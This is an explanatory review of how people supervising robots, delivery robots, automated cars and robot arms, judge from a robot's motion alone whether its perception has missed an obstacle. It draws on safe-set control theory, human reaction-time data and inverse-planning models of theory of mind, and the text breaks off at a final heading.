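# How human supervisors infer robot perception failures from observed robot motion

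## The supervisor's problem: judging what a robot has not seen

Robots that move on their own, such as delivery robots, automated cars and factory arms, act on a picture of their surroundings that software builds from sensor data. Because that picture is sometimes wrong, many of these robots work under a supervisor, a person who watches the robot and can stop it, steer it or clear its way. The supervisor can usually see the surroundings well enough, but often can only learn about the robot's picture of them by watching how it moves.

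Suppose a delivery robot is rolling down a corridor at one metre per second towards a cardboard box five metres ahead, and an employee nearby has a remote stop button. The robot may have detected the box and be planning to steer around it in three seconds, or it may have missed the box and be going to hit it in five. For the first three seconds, its motion is the same in both cases. If the employee presses the button now, they may stop a robot that needed no help. If they wait, they will have better evidence but less time to act on it. *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (McPherson, Scobee and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with simulated vehicles built around almost exactly this decision.

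### From the sensor to the stop button

There are six steps between the box and the button. A camera or laser scanner detects the box, and recognition software adds it to the robot's internal map (sensing). Other software chooses a path around whatever the map contains (planning). Motors and brakes make the robot follow that path (motion). The employee watches the robot (observation), decides whether it has registered the box (judgement), and presses the button or doesn't (intervention).

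The employee can see only one of the robot's three links, the motion, and so has to reason backwards from the path to a plan that would produce it, and from that plan to a map on which it would make sense. In *Towards Mutual Understanding between Mortals and Machines in Motion for Safety*, a dissertation on this kind of supervision, McPherson (2022) argues that people's wider awareness of their surroundings can save robots from situations nobody foresaw, but only if those people can follow what the robot is doing.

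The hidden links also delay the visible signs of a failure. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyzes a case in which an automated car approaches a stopped one. A detector searches the camera images for objects, and a second program, the tracker, keeps a record of what the detector has found. The tracker drops the stopped car only after the detector has missed it nine times in a row, and five more misses then lead to a crash. During the first nine misses, the tracker still has the stopped car on record, so the approaching car presumably drives as it normally would. Someone watching only how the car drives would therefore have just the last five misses in which to notice the failure.

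### Perception failures and their look-alikes

A perception failure occurs when a robot's sensing or recognition gives it a wrong picture of its surroundings. The most important kind here is the missed detection, in which the robot does not register an object that is there, so the planner treats the way as clear and the robot carries on. In a false detection, the robot registers an object that does not exist. In cars this typically causes "phantom braking", according to *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), which also describes the results of two subtler failures. A car that puts a real object in the wrong position misjudges the distance and may still collide with it. A car that misidentifies an object, for example by taking a pedestrian for a stationary object, may choose a manoeuvre that does not fit the situation.

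All of these can be dangerous. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) ran 18,356 simulations of an automated car crossing a junction without traffic lights. In about half of them, they corrupted the information passing from the car's perception to its control software. Missed vehicles, phantom vehicles, blind regions, angular shifts in position and delays of roughly 0.3 to 0.6 seconds each significantly raised the odds of a collision. Errors in the perceived distance of other vehicles reduced the safety margin but did not cause a statistically significant rise in collisions. Nobody was supervising these cars, so the study measures danger, not how well people recognise it. Still, it suggests that asking whether the robot has registered the obstacle is slightly too narrow, because a robot can register an obstacle late or in the wrong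 place and still hit it.

Other failures have nothing to do with perception. In a planning failure, the robot perceives its surroundings correctly but makes a bad plan. In an actuation failure, perception and the plan are both right, but the wheels, brakes or joints do not carry the plan out. A delivery robot with a jammed steering motor heads straight for the box, just like one whose camera missed it.

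Researchers who study recordings of failed robots at leisure face the same difficulty. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sorts failed attempts at household-type tasks by the errors an observer could see. Its two main labels are planning failure, where the robot goes for the wrong target or does things in the wrong order, and execution failure, where it tries the right thing but does it badly. It marks unclassifiable failures as indeterminate and has no label for perception. A robot that grasps the basket when it should have grasped the cloth counts as a planning failure, though its recognition software might have confused the two objects. For this reason, *Embodied First Exam* (2026), another set of robot tests, keeps separate lists of visible phenomena, such as a loss of balance or a lost hold, and root causes, which include wrong perception.

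People who deal with robots face to face do no better. In *Helping or watching it happen*, Stedtler, Harrison and Fantasia (2026) review earlier work and report that experts and laypeople alike commonly struggle to link a robot's visible symptoms to their causes. In their own study, seventeen people played noughts and crosses against a humanoid robot, and for two thirds of them the robot sometimes paused for four or ten seconds before putting down its ball. The researchers had programmed the pauses, and an operator was choosing the robot's pre-recorded movements, but the players learned this only afterwards. During the game, a pause could easily have looked to them like the robot struggling to make out the board.

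The cause may matter little to a supervisor deciding whether to stop the robot, since the robot must not reach the box whatever the reason. It matters more for choosing the remedy. Moving the box out of the way helps whether the robot failed to detect it or its steering motor jammed, but marking the box on the robot's map helps only with the missed detection. The cause also affects what the supervisor should expect next time, because a robot that overlooks cardboard will probably overlook it again.

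### Two ways to be wrong

If one sets the look-alikes aside and assumes that a robot avoids whatever it detects, each encounter with an obstacle has four possible outcomes.

| | Supervisor steps in | Supervisor leaves the robot alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot detected the obstacle** | Unnecessary intervention: costs time, attention and an interrupted task | Correct: the robot goes round the obstacle unaided |
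| **Robot missed the obstacle** | Correct, if the supervisor acts in time | Overlooked failure: costs a collision |

McPherson and colleagues call an unnecessary intervention a "false positive". A single one is usually harmless, but a supervisor who watches a dozen robots and keeps rescuing ones that don't need it has less attention left for the one that does. Overlooked failures include those in which the supervisor steps in too late. The harm they do depends on what the robot hits, which might be a box or a child. In McPherson and colleagues' game, participants lost half as many points for clearing an obstacle as for a crash.

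A supervisor who presses the button sooner prevents some collisions but also interrupts more robots that were about to turn. Because changing how cautious the supervisor is only trades one error for the other, reducing both requires better evidence or a better interpretation of it.

Feedback is lopsided as well. After an overlooked failure there is a crash, and the supervisor knows what happened. After an intervention the robot stands still in front of the box whether it had registered the box or not, and nothing in the scene tells the employee which it was. An employee who always presses early could go on for months in the belief that every press had been necessary. (Experimenters with a simulated robot can look up what it had detected. That is one good reason to study the problem in simulation.)

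### Prior, likelihood ratio, posterior

Probability theory gives a standard for how much a supervisor should conclude from a robot's motion. Supervisors do not calculate these probabilities in their heads, but the calculation shows what a good judgement would have to take into account.

The prior probability is how likely a miss is before the supervisor has any evidence from the robot's motion. A sensible value is the failure rate, the share of encounters in which the robot misses the obstacle. If the delivery robot misses one box in five, the prior is 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4.

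The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the robot's motion suggests that it missed or detected the obstacle. It is the probability of the observed motion if the robot missed the obstacle, divided by the probability of the same motion if the robot detected it. A ratio above 1 is evidence of a miss, a ratio below 1 is evidence of a detection, and a ratio of 1 means the motion is not evidence for either.

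The posterior probability is how likely a miss is once the supervisor has taken the motion into account. In the form of odds, the rule that connects the three is a single multiplication:

$$\frac{P(\text{missed} \mid \text{motion})}{P(\text{detected} \mid \text{motion})} = \frac{P(\text{missed})}{P(\text{detected})} \times \frac{P(\text{motion} \mid \text{missed})}{P(\text{motion} \mid \text{detected})}$$

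Suppose, using invented numbers, that five metres from the box, 98 per cent of robots that missed it are still driving straight, as are 96 per cent of those that detected it. The likelihood ratio for driving straight is about 1.02, and the probability of a miss stays at 20 per cent. At a metre and a half, only 10 per cent of the robots that detected the box are still driving straight, compared with the same 98 per cent of those that missed it. The ratio is now 9.8, which raises the probability of a miss to about 71 per cent. If the robot turns at that distance, the ratio is 2 to 90, and the probability falls to about half a per cent.

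Now suppose the robot misses only one box in a hundred. The same straight path at a metre and a half, with the same ratio of 9.8, gives a probability of only 9 per cent that it has missed this one. Two supervisors who watch identical motion can therefore be right to reach different conclusions if their robots have different failure rates.

Supervisors can get both inputs wrong. They may misjudge the failure rate, and they have to estimate the likelihood ratio from an internal model of how the robot moves and what it can do. A supervisor who believes that the robot always turns at three metres will read a straight path at two metres as a sign of a perception failure. If the robot actually turns at one and a half metres, the supervisor has reasoned correctly from a wrong model and reached a false alarm.

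### Where people supervise robots by watching them

Supervisors of mobile robots can commonly see more than the robot's motion. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to watch a simulated robot explore tunnels and help it when it got into difficulty. The participants' screen showed the robot's map, planned route and camera feeds. Novices stepped in earlier than people with more experience. Most of the difficulties were visible, such as the robot getting stuck in a narrow passage, so the study concerns a related task and not the detection of obstacles the robot had missed.

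Bystanders sometimes infer from a robot's motion alone that it has detected them. *Look Further* (2026) studied a delivery robot in residential buildings, where one participant described "a sense of security" on feeling that the robot had recognised them and was moving out of their way. Many of the others said they had barely felt any difference between the robot's ways of moving. These people were sharing a space with the robot, not supervising it, but their answers suggest that people can miss a cue that is present in a robot's path.

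Human oversight of automated cars takes two forms that are easy to confuse. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, draws on letters he sent to seven companies in February 2026. It describes remote staff who give guidance when a car cannot proceed or its software is uncertain how to. Waymo, one of the seven, states that its remote staff answer specific requests and do not continuously monitor the cars. This arrangement offers little protection against missed detections, because software that has not detected an obstacle has no basis for requesting help with it. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", by contrast, requires constant human supervision, according to the senator's office. Its driver therefore faces the supervisor's problem, including silent failures, in which the system gives no warning and only the car's behaviour shows that something is wrong.

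Robot arms are the third setting. Many now run learned policies, which are control programs trained on data rather than written by hand, and people watch the arms during training and correct them. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated arm in three tasks. They tended to take over after progress towards the goal had stalled or reversed. The quality of the arm's single action at that moment hardly distinguished takeovers from other moments. If this finding carries over to missed obstacles, supervisors will tend to step in too late, because a robot that has missed an obstacle keeps progressing towards its goal until it hits the obstacle. Some developers of learned policies avoid relying on past motion. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), the operator previews the path that the policy predicts for the arm and takes over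 before the error happens.

Engineers have nonetheless relied heavily on the assumption that supervisors judge well. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) points out that existing methods for learning from corrections assume people can accurately predict when a robot needs correcting, and that earlier work had not checked this. Even fewer studies remove the maps, camera feeds and previews and leave the supervisor with only the robot's motion. The experiment by McPherson and colleagues, which had twelve participants, is one of them.

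## What a robot's path reveals, and when

The delivery robot in the corridor at first moves the same way whether or not it has detected the box. Its motion becomes evidence only once a robot that had detected the box would take a different path from one that hadn't.

When a robot starts to turn away from the box depends on its steering software as well as its sensors. A robot that keeps far away from everything on its map starts to turn many metres before the box, while one that holds its course for as long as it safely can starts to turn just in front of it. Control engineers have a precise way to calculate how long a robot can safely hold its course.

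### Keep-out set, backward-reachable set and safe set

A robot's state is the information needed to work out where it can go next. For a simple vehicle, that means its position and heading, plus its speed if the speed can change. McPherson and colleagues use three sets of states.

The keep-out set contains the states the robot must never enter, in this case those where it touches an obstacle. The backward-reachable set contains every state from which no way of steering guarantees that the robot will stay out of the keep-out set. It includes the keep-out set itself and a zone in front of the obstacle where the robot hasn't hit it yet but no longer has room to avoid it. All other states make up the safe set, from which at least one way of steering keeps the robot clear of the obstacle indefinitely.

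A car one metre from a wall is in the backward-reachable set if it is driving towards the wall at speed, but in the safe set if it is driving away. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) computed the safe set of a small car on a race track. The set shrank inwards from the track's edges as the car's speed rose, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn.

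To find the edge of the safe set, engineers calculate a value for every state. They assume that the robot steers as well as it possibly can from there on, and take the smallest gap between robot and obstacle at any time on that journey:

$$V(x) = \max_{\text{steering}} \; \min_{t \ge 0} \; \text{gap}(t)$$

The gap counts as negative when the robot overlaps the obstacle. If $V$ is positive, the robot still has room to spare. If it is negative, even perfect steering ends in a collision. Where $V$ is zero, perfect steering just grazes the obstacle, and that is the edge of the safe set. (The full definition also allows for disturbances, which are pushes that the robot does not control, and assumes the worst ones within a stated limit.)

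### Why the two cases look the same until the last moment

Under minimally invasive control, the robot follows its planner's route while $V$ is positive and switches to the best evasive steering when $V$ reaches zero. The robots in McPherson and colleagues' experiment used this method. Engineers like it because it leaves the planner unrestricted almost everywhere and still guarantees safety, provided the robot has detected the obstacle and the model of its motion is right.

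This design is close to the worst possible one for a supervisor. Suppose that the planner ignores obstacles and leaves them to the evasive steering. A robot that has detected the box calculates $V$, finds it positive and follows the planner. A robot that has missed the box has detected nothing to avoid, so it follows the planner too. The two robots move identically, and the likelihood ratio stays at exactly 1 until they reach the edge of the safe set. McPherson acknowledges in his dissertation that the human "is only informed of safety at the last possible moment".

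A planner that takes obstacles into account may not help much. McPherson sketches a robot approaching a person, with a planner that both avoids collisions and minimises steering effort. The robot misses the person but passes worryingly close, because a wider curve would cost more effort. Other avoidance methods could show a detection sooner. Wang and colleagues describe one that keeps adjusting the planned steering by the smallest amount that satisfies a safety condition, and these adjustments can begin before the robot reaches the edge. (Confusingly, they call that method "minimally invasive" and the last-moment switch "least restrictive".)

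Late evidence also limits what the supervisor can do. By the time a straight path indicates that the robot has missed an obstacle, it has already left the safe set, so none of the manoeuvres in its own model are sure to prevent a collision. The supervisor needs a remedy outside that model. McPherson and colleagues' participants could remove the obstacle at any time before contact, but an employee with a stop button may not have such a remedy. Suppose the delivery robot travels at one metre per second and needs half a metre to stop, and its software relies on braking at the last moment. If the employee notices 40 centimetres from the box that the robot hasn't braked, and the brakes come on at that instant, it still hits the box at almost half its original speed.

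### A worked example: the last turning point

The vehicle in McPherson and colleagues' experiment moves at a constant 3 units per second and can turn at most 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per second. Its tightest circle therefore has a radius of $R = 3$ units, which is the speed divided by the maximum turn rate.

Now put a round obstacle of radius $r$ dead ahead. If the vehicle turns as sharply as it can, it follows a circle whose centre lies 3 units to its side. It just grazes the obstacle if the centres of the two circles are $R + r$ apart. By Pythagoras' theorem, the distance $d$ from the last possible turning point to the obstacle's centre satisfies

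$$d^2 + R^2 = (R + r)^2, \quad\text{so}\quad d = \sqrt{2Rr + r^2}$$

For an illustrative obstacle radius of $r = 1$, the last turning point is $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$ units from the obstacle's centre and 1.65 units from its edge. At 3 units per second, a vehicle that doesn't turn there would hit the obstacle 0.55 seconds later. Before that point, a vehicle that has detected the obstacle may drive exactly like one that has missed it.

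McPherson and colleagues also tested a more cautious controller, which treated each obstacle as twice its real size. With $r = 2$ in the formula, the vehicle turns 4 units from the centre. The real edge is 3 units away at that point, so the supervisor has a second before impact, almost twice as long as with the less cautious controller on the same vehicle and sensors.

Other changes let the vehicle turn later. If it is heading for a point halfway between the obstacle's centre and its side, a smaller swerve is enough, so it can wait until 0.36 seconds before impact. If it could turn twice as fast, it could wait until 0.33 seconds before hitting an obstacle dead ahead, rather than 0.55, so better steering makes the robot harder to supervise. A larger obstacle requires an earlier turn, but even in front of a long flat wall, the vehicle can wait until one second before impact.

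### Half a second against human reactions

Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, asked 1,469 adults to press a button as soon as a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. They took 0.23 seconds on average, well under 0.55 seconds, but they had nothing to decide. In *Age-related changes in motor planning for prior intentions*, people had half a second to press a left or right key to match an arrow. Younger people took 0.37 seconds and older people took 0.41.

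People take even longer when the scene is busier. In *Change blindness in simulated driving in individuals with homonymous visual field loss*, participants with normal vision took an average of 0.86 seconds to detect a change in a simulated driving scene. A supervisor who took that long would be too late with the controller that uses the obstacle's real size, but would have 0.14 seconds to spare with the cautious one. Participants in these experiments weren't judging what a robot had detected, so the results give only a rough idea of how long supervisors would take.

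Supervisors must also notice that a turn has not happened, which is harder than responding to an event, as people do in a reaction test. No signal marks the vehicle's last turning point, so the supervisor has to know where it is. The sideways movement is also small at first. After $t$ seconds, a vehicle turning as sharply as it can has moved sideways by about $1.5t^2$ units, which is only 0.06 units after a fifth of a second. If the supervisor needs to see a shift of 0.1 units to be sure of a turn, they must wait about 0.26 seconds before they can tell that the vehicle has not turned. After that wait and the fastest of the reaction times above, 0.06 seconds remain to move the mouse to the obstacle and click.

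Watching several robots makes this worse, since the supervisor can look directly at only one at a time. *The effect of eccentricity on visual motion prediction in peripheral vision* reports that people reacted to motion significantly more slowly when it was 8 degrees or more from where they were looking than when it was 4 degrees away.

With robots like these, a supervisor who waits for the evidence will often intervene too late. Supervisors have to act while the two cases still look the same, relying on their own idea of where the safe set ends and accepting some unnecessary interventions.

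### Other causes of the same motion

The example assumed that a vehicle always turns in time to avoid an obstacle it has detected, and never turns otherwise. Real robots violate both assumptions, and every exception brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1.

A robot may turn too late to avoid an obstacle it has detected. Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, simulated a vehicle of the same type crossing an enclosure with four round obstacles. The vehicle had their exact positions and switched to evasive steering at the edge of its safe set. But it could change its steering only every 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, and it could leave that set between updates. Depending on the interval, only 5 to 11 of every 100 runs were free of collisions. When Borquez enlarged the zone outside the safe set by the distance the vehicle could cover between updates,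 67 to 86 of every 100 runs were free of collisions.

With updates every 0.2 seconds, the original controller failed in 95 of 100 runs. A vehicle that missed every obstacle could have failed in at most 100, so even a collision would have been weak evidence of a missed detection, with a likelihood ratio of no more than about 1.05. The depth of the collision would have been better evidence, but it would have come too late for an observer to step in. These vehicles typically overlapped the obstacle by less than three centimetres, whereas a vehicle that has missed an obstacle is more likely to hit it squarely.

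A supervisor who doesn't know where the robot is heading may mistake a turn towards its destination for a turn away from the box, or a detour it has already begun for its normal route. Efficient paths are slow to reveal the destination. In McPherson's example with two possible destinations, a vehicle on an efficient path took three times as long to move clearly to the correct side as one on a path designed to show its destination early.

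What a robot detects can even determine its goal. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (2024) describes a simulated robot that had learned from examples to head for one flag if its way was clear and for another if it detected an obstacle. An observer can tell from the robot's direction whether it has detected an obstacle, long before it has to swerve, but only if they know this rule.

When a robot's wheels slip sideways, it can appear to be starting an avoidance turn even though it has detected nothing. A loss of grip can also carry a robot straight on when it is trying to turn. Borquez's vehicle drifted randomly by up to a tenth of its speed. Drift of a tenth of its speed would push McPherson and colleagues' vehicle sideways by 0.06 units in a fifth of a second, exactly as far as its sharpest turn would move it in that time. A supervisor who can see which way the vehicle is pointing could still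 tell the drift from the turn.

A phantom object can hide a missed detection. Suppose the delivery robot has missed the box but registers a non-existent object a metre in front of it, and stops. The employee sees the robot stopped before the box and concludes that it has detected the box. When the phantom disappears from the robot's map, the robot drives into the box.

A perception error that has little effect on a robot's behaviour can be more dangerous than one that has a conspicuous effect. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) contrasts an error that sends an automated car on a large detour with one that changes its behaviour far less but makes it hit an object. A supervisor who watches for odd movements would be more likely to notice the harmless detour.

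### Failures that leave no trace

Researchers who evaluate perception software have a measure of how much a detection error changes a vehicle's plans. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) introduces the "planning KL-divergence", or PKL. A planner trained on recorded drives predicts where the car will be at a series of future moments, first from the objects that are really there and then from those the detector reported. PKL adds up the differences between the two predictions:

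$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{t} D_{KL}\big(p(x_t \mid \text{real objects}) \,\|\, p(x_t \mid \text{detected objects})\big)$$

$D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of a likelihood ratio. If the detector's only error is a missed obstacle, each term measures how strongly a car that did detect the obstacle would, on average, reveal this to an ideal observer through its position at that moment. A score of 0 means the error doesn't change the predicted path, so the observer learns nothing. In *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024), the predictions reach up to four seconds ahead, so a high score can come from a difference that a supervisor cannot see yet.

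Many missed detections barely change the robot's path. *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) weights each error by how sensitive the car's plan is to the object, and some objects have hardly any influence. A car driving forwards can usually miss an obstacle behind it without consequence. The supervisor can safely overlook such a miss, but loses a warning that the detector is unreliable. For example, a robot might miss half the boxes along the walls of a corridor and still drive normally until it misses one in the middle.

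Dangerous errors can be just as hard to see. Suppose McPherson and colleagues' vehicle detects the obstacle of radius 1 but registers its radius as 0.9. The vehicle turns to avoid the obstacle, so the supervisor has no reason to suspect an error, but it turns 0.05 seconds too late and clips the obstacle.

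## How people work out what another agent has seen

Unlike an ideal observer, supervisors don't know for certain how a robot moves after a detection or after a miss, but they have a lifetime of practice at inferring what other people have seen. When a pedestrian steps into the path of a bus without slowing down, onlookers immediately conclude that the pedestrian hasn't seen it. Psychologists use the term theory of mind, or mentalizing, for the ability to explain what others do by what they want, believe and perceive.

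### Planning in reverse

A planner starts from a goal and a set of beliefs and works out what to do. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2009) proposes that observers run this process backwards. They assume that the agent acts sensibly and favour the goals and beliefs that would make its movements most likely.

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, added what the agent has perceived. For a single action, their rule is

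$$P(b_0, b_1, d, p, s \mid a) \;\propto\; P(a \mid b_1, d)\; P(b_1 \mid p, b_0)\; P(p \mid s)\; P(b_0, d, s)$$

Here $a$ is the action, $s$ is the situation (where everything is), and $p$ is the agent's percept. The agent's beliefs are $b_0$ before the percept and $b_1$ after it, and $d$ is its desires, or goals. The sign $\propto$ means the observer must still rescale the results to add up to 1.

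The factors on the right are easiest to read from the end. $P(b_0, d, s)$ is what the observer thought likely beforehand. $P(p \mid s)$ is how likely an agent in that situation is to have that percept, and $P(b_1 \mid p, b_0)$ describes how the percept changes its beliefs. $P(a \mid b_1, d)$ is how likely the agent is to choose the action, given what it now believes and wants. The model assumes that agents usually choose the best action, but not always:

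$$P(a \mid b_1, d) \;\propto\; e^{\beta U(a)}$$

$U(a)$ is the value the agent can expect from the action, minus the effort it takes. An agent with a $\beta$ of 0 acts at random, and one with a high $\beta$ almost always picks the best action.

The supervisor in the corridor knows the situation, because the box is in plain view, and has a fair idea of the robot's desires, because delivery robots are built to avoid obstacles. Only the robot's percept is in doubt. The model as it stands can't be used to infer that the robot missed the box, because Baker and colleagues assume that an agent registers everything in its line of sight. If a robot drives at a visible box, the model can explain the motion only by strange desires or a random slip.

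A simple repair is to set $P(p \mid s)$ equal to the failure rate for a percept without the box. If the observer is also sure of the goal, the formula then reduces to the same multiplication of odds used for any missed detection. But participants in Baker and colleagues' experiments never had to judge an agent whose eyes might have failed.

### Food trucks and hidden carts

In the first experiment, 16 people watched animations of a student crossing a campus to buy lunch from a Korean, a Lebanese or a Mexican food truck. The campus has only two parking spots, and a building hides the far one from the student's starting point. In one animation he walks past the Korean truck, rounds the building, sees the Lebanese truck, turns back and goes to the Korean one. Participants concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. The Mexican truck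 never appears in the scene, so they can't have just assumed that he wanted the truck he ended up at.

Across 73 such scenarios, participants rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had first believed about the far spot. Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings with the predictions of their full model and three simpler ones. One assumed that the agent always knows where everything is, and another assumed that walking takes no effort. The third converted movement towards each truck directly into ratings, without representing mental states, using weights fitted to the participants' answers.

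The second experiment was a closer test of how people work out what an agent has seen. Online, 176 people looked at pictures of an agent's path among three food carts whose positions only the agent could see. They knew that it preferred the Afghan cart to the Burmese and the Burmese to the Colombian, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. In one picture, the agent can see the north spot from the start, walks until it can see the west spot, and then goes back to the north. Participants overwhelmingly placed the Burmese cart in the north and the Afghan cart in the west, where the agent had presumably found it closed. To infer this, they had to reconstruct what the agent saw at each point.

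The table shows how closely each model's predictions matched people's average ratings. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Model | Desires (first experiment) | Beliefs (first experiment) | Cart positions (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full inverse planning | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent always knows the truth | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
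| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

These fits are good, but they describe averages across participants, which can follow a model closely even if individuals are often wrong. The participants' task was also easier than the supervisor's. In the first experiment, the display marked the area the agent could see at each step, so participants didn't have to work out how far it could see. Baker and colleagues also left out five scenarios in which the path made no sense for a rational agent, but a robot with a fault may well take paths like those.

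### A robot passes a doorway

Suppose a robot is taking a parcel to a room off a corridor, and its supervisor sees it pass the room's open doorway without slowing. Suppose also that it misses one doorway in five. When it has detected the doorway it wants, it slows to turn in 95 times out of 100, and the other five are slips of the kind that $\beta$ allows for. When it has missed the doorway, it carries on without slowing 98 times out of 100. (All these numbers are invented.)

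The likelihood ratio is 0.98 divided by 0.05, or 19.6. That turns prior odds of 1 to 4 into odds of 4.9 to 1, so the probability that the robot missed the doorway rises from 20 to 83 per cent.

Now suppose the supervisor isn't sure where the robot is going. There is an even chance that it has already delivered the parcel and is heading to a charger at the end of the corridor. In that case it has no reason to slow down, whether or not it has detected the doorway. The supervisor now has four possibilities to compare.

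| Destination | Doorway | Prior | Chance of passing without slowing | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room | Detected | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.020 |
| Room | Missed | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.098 |
| Charger | Detected | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.392 |
| Charger | Missed | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.098 |

The products add up to 0.608, and the two rows with a missed doorway account for 0.196 of that, so the probability of a miss is only 32 per cent. The supervisor has mainly learned where the robot is going, since the probability that it is heading for the charger has risen from 50 to 81 per cent. Even a little doubt about the destination lowers the probability of a miss. If the supervisor gives the charger a prior probability of just 10 per cent, it falls from 83 to 63 per cent.

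*What Are They Up To?* reports four experiments on recognising intentions, which it treats as weighing what the observer sees against how likely each intention was to begin with. Telling supervisors the robot's destination could therefore help them spot perception failures, even though the destination contains no information about the sensors.

It is easier to infer from a robot's motion whether it has seen an obstacle than whether it has seen a doorway. A robot has reason to avoid a box whether it is going to the room or the charger, so a supervisor who is unsure of the destination still has some reason to suspect that a robot heading straight for the box hasn't seen it. The exception is a robot that may touch things on purpose, such as one that pushes light objects aside.

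Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) point out in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* that people often act from habit, and that an observer who always looks for a plan will misread them. Similarly, a robot that follows a stored route may pass a doorway it has detected, because nothing in its program connects the doorway with its route.

### Robots that don't see as people do

An observer who knows the robot's goal still needs to know what its sensors can detect. To judge what another person can see, observers can use their own eyesight as a guide. *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds* argues that conclusions about an agent also depend on what kind of mind the observer takes it to have, so two people can interpret the same action differently. Such differences can easily arise when the agent is a robot.

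The width of a robot's view is a basic example. People can see across more than 180 degrees, but the camera of Pepper, a humanoid robot about 1.2 metres tall, covers 54.4 degrees. Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2026), in *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*, asked 41 people whether Pepper could see particular tools and parts on the table in front of it. Without any visual aid, they were right 66 per cent of the time, which the researchers could not firmly distinguish from guessing. Even so, they rated their confidence at 5.7 out of 7 on average. They took an average of 9.6 seconds to answer, while a supervisor may have only about half a second before a collision.

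These people judged which objects were within a robot's view without seeing the robot's path, but the same mistake would distort judgements based on motion. A doorway one metre to the side of Pepper's path leaves the camera's view while it is still about two metres ahead, unless the robot turns its head. A supervisor who assumes the robot's field of view is as wide as a human's would expect it to keep seeing the doorway until the robot is level with it.

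*Do You See what I See?* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2020) tested how well people track what a robot knows when its senses may differ from theirs. Its four experiments involved 155 people and used videos of the robot Pepper with two baskets in front of it. An experimenter put a ball in one basket, drew a curtain in front of the robot and moved the ball to the other basket. When asked where the ball was, the robot pointed to a basket. An eye tracker recorded which of the robot's arms participants glanced at before the robot pointed. A glance at the arm on the side of the first basket meant that the participant thought the robot had missed the move.

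Thellman and Ziemke report the direction of these glances but not how quickly they came. Only about 38 per cent of participants in each trial made a usable glance, so most of the results come from very few people.

The first experiment tested what people assume about a robot's vision. Thirty people saw a version with a blackout curtain, and 11 of the 13 who made a usable glance expected the robot to have missed the ball's move, as it would unless it could see through the cloth. Another thirty saw a version with a transparent shower curtain, through which a person could have watched the ball. Six of the ten usable glances went to the new basket's side and four to the old one's, which is consistent with chance. So people assumed that the robot couldn't see more than a human, but were unsure whether it could see as much. Ten glances are too few to rule out a moderate preference for either side.

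The second experiment tested hearing. Thirty people watched the blackout version with baskets that made distinctive sounds whenever the experimenter handled them. All eight usable glances went to the left arm. According to the article's description of the design, this means the participants thought the robot had not heard the move. But the article cites the result as evidence of the opposite, that people credit robots with human hearing. One of these statements must be a mistake, and the result supports neither reading until someone finds out which.

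Practice seemed to help. In the third experiment, the people from the vision experiment then watched a robot whose eyesight did not match what they expected. It pointed to the right basket despite the blackout curtain, or to the wrong one despite the transparent curtain. Only 26 per cent of usable glances were correct in the first trial. Most of the improvement came after that single demonstration, when the figure rose to 64 per cent. It was 73, 75 and 69 per cent in the last three trials.

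Before each trial in the fourth experiment, 32 people read a sentence about what the robot could or could not sense, and 33 others did not. The informed group was right in 24 of 38 usable glances (63 per cent) and the others in 16 of 36 (44 per cent). This difference was not statistically significant, and Thellman and Ziemke conclude that verbal information may not help much, but 74 glances is a small sample for that conclusion. When the sentence said that the robot could see through opaque things, the informed group did significantly better, by 42 percentage points.

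All four experiments asked people to predict a robot's next action from what it could sense. A supervisor has to do the reverse and infer what the robot has sensed from how it moves. Only the third experiment involved anything similar, because its participants could learn about the robot's eyesight from the robot's actions.

### Watching robots that are still learning

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and repeats those that earn rewards. If an observer sees a robot trained this way knock over a vase early in its training, the robot may have failed to detect the vase, or it may have detected the vase but not yet learned to avoid it.

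People who watch learning robots seem to think mainly of the second kind of explanation. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine people as they watched a simulated agent learn to cross a frozen lake without falling through holes. Many of the participants' 264 statements concerned how the agent made decisions (50), what it knew (36), what its goals were (23) or how it learned (18). Remarks about what it perceived were too rare to form a separate category.

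In a second study, 34 people watched videos of two simulated robots, one learning to clean a room without breaking vases and the other learning to push a box of medicine across a table. Their estimates of how much the robots had learned rose over time, along with the robots' actual performance. Participants often said at first that a robot lacked knowledge, but they had almost stopped saying so by the last videos. Hilpert and colleagues asked about goals, knowledge, decisions and learning but not separately about perception, so this study can't show how often people would have thought about what the robots perceived.

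Neither study asked anyone to detect a perception failure. Still, if supervisors rarely think about perception unprompted, they may attribute a missed detection to inexperience and expect more training to fix it, even when the camera is pointing the wrong way and training won't help.

### Do observers model the robot at all?

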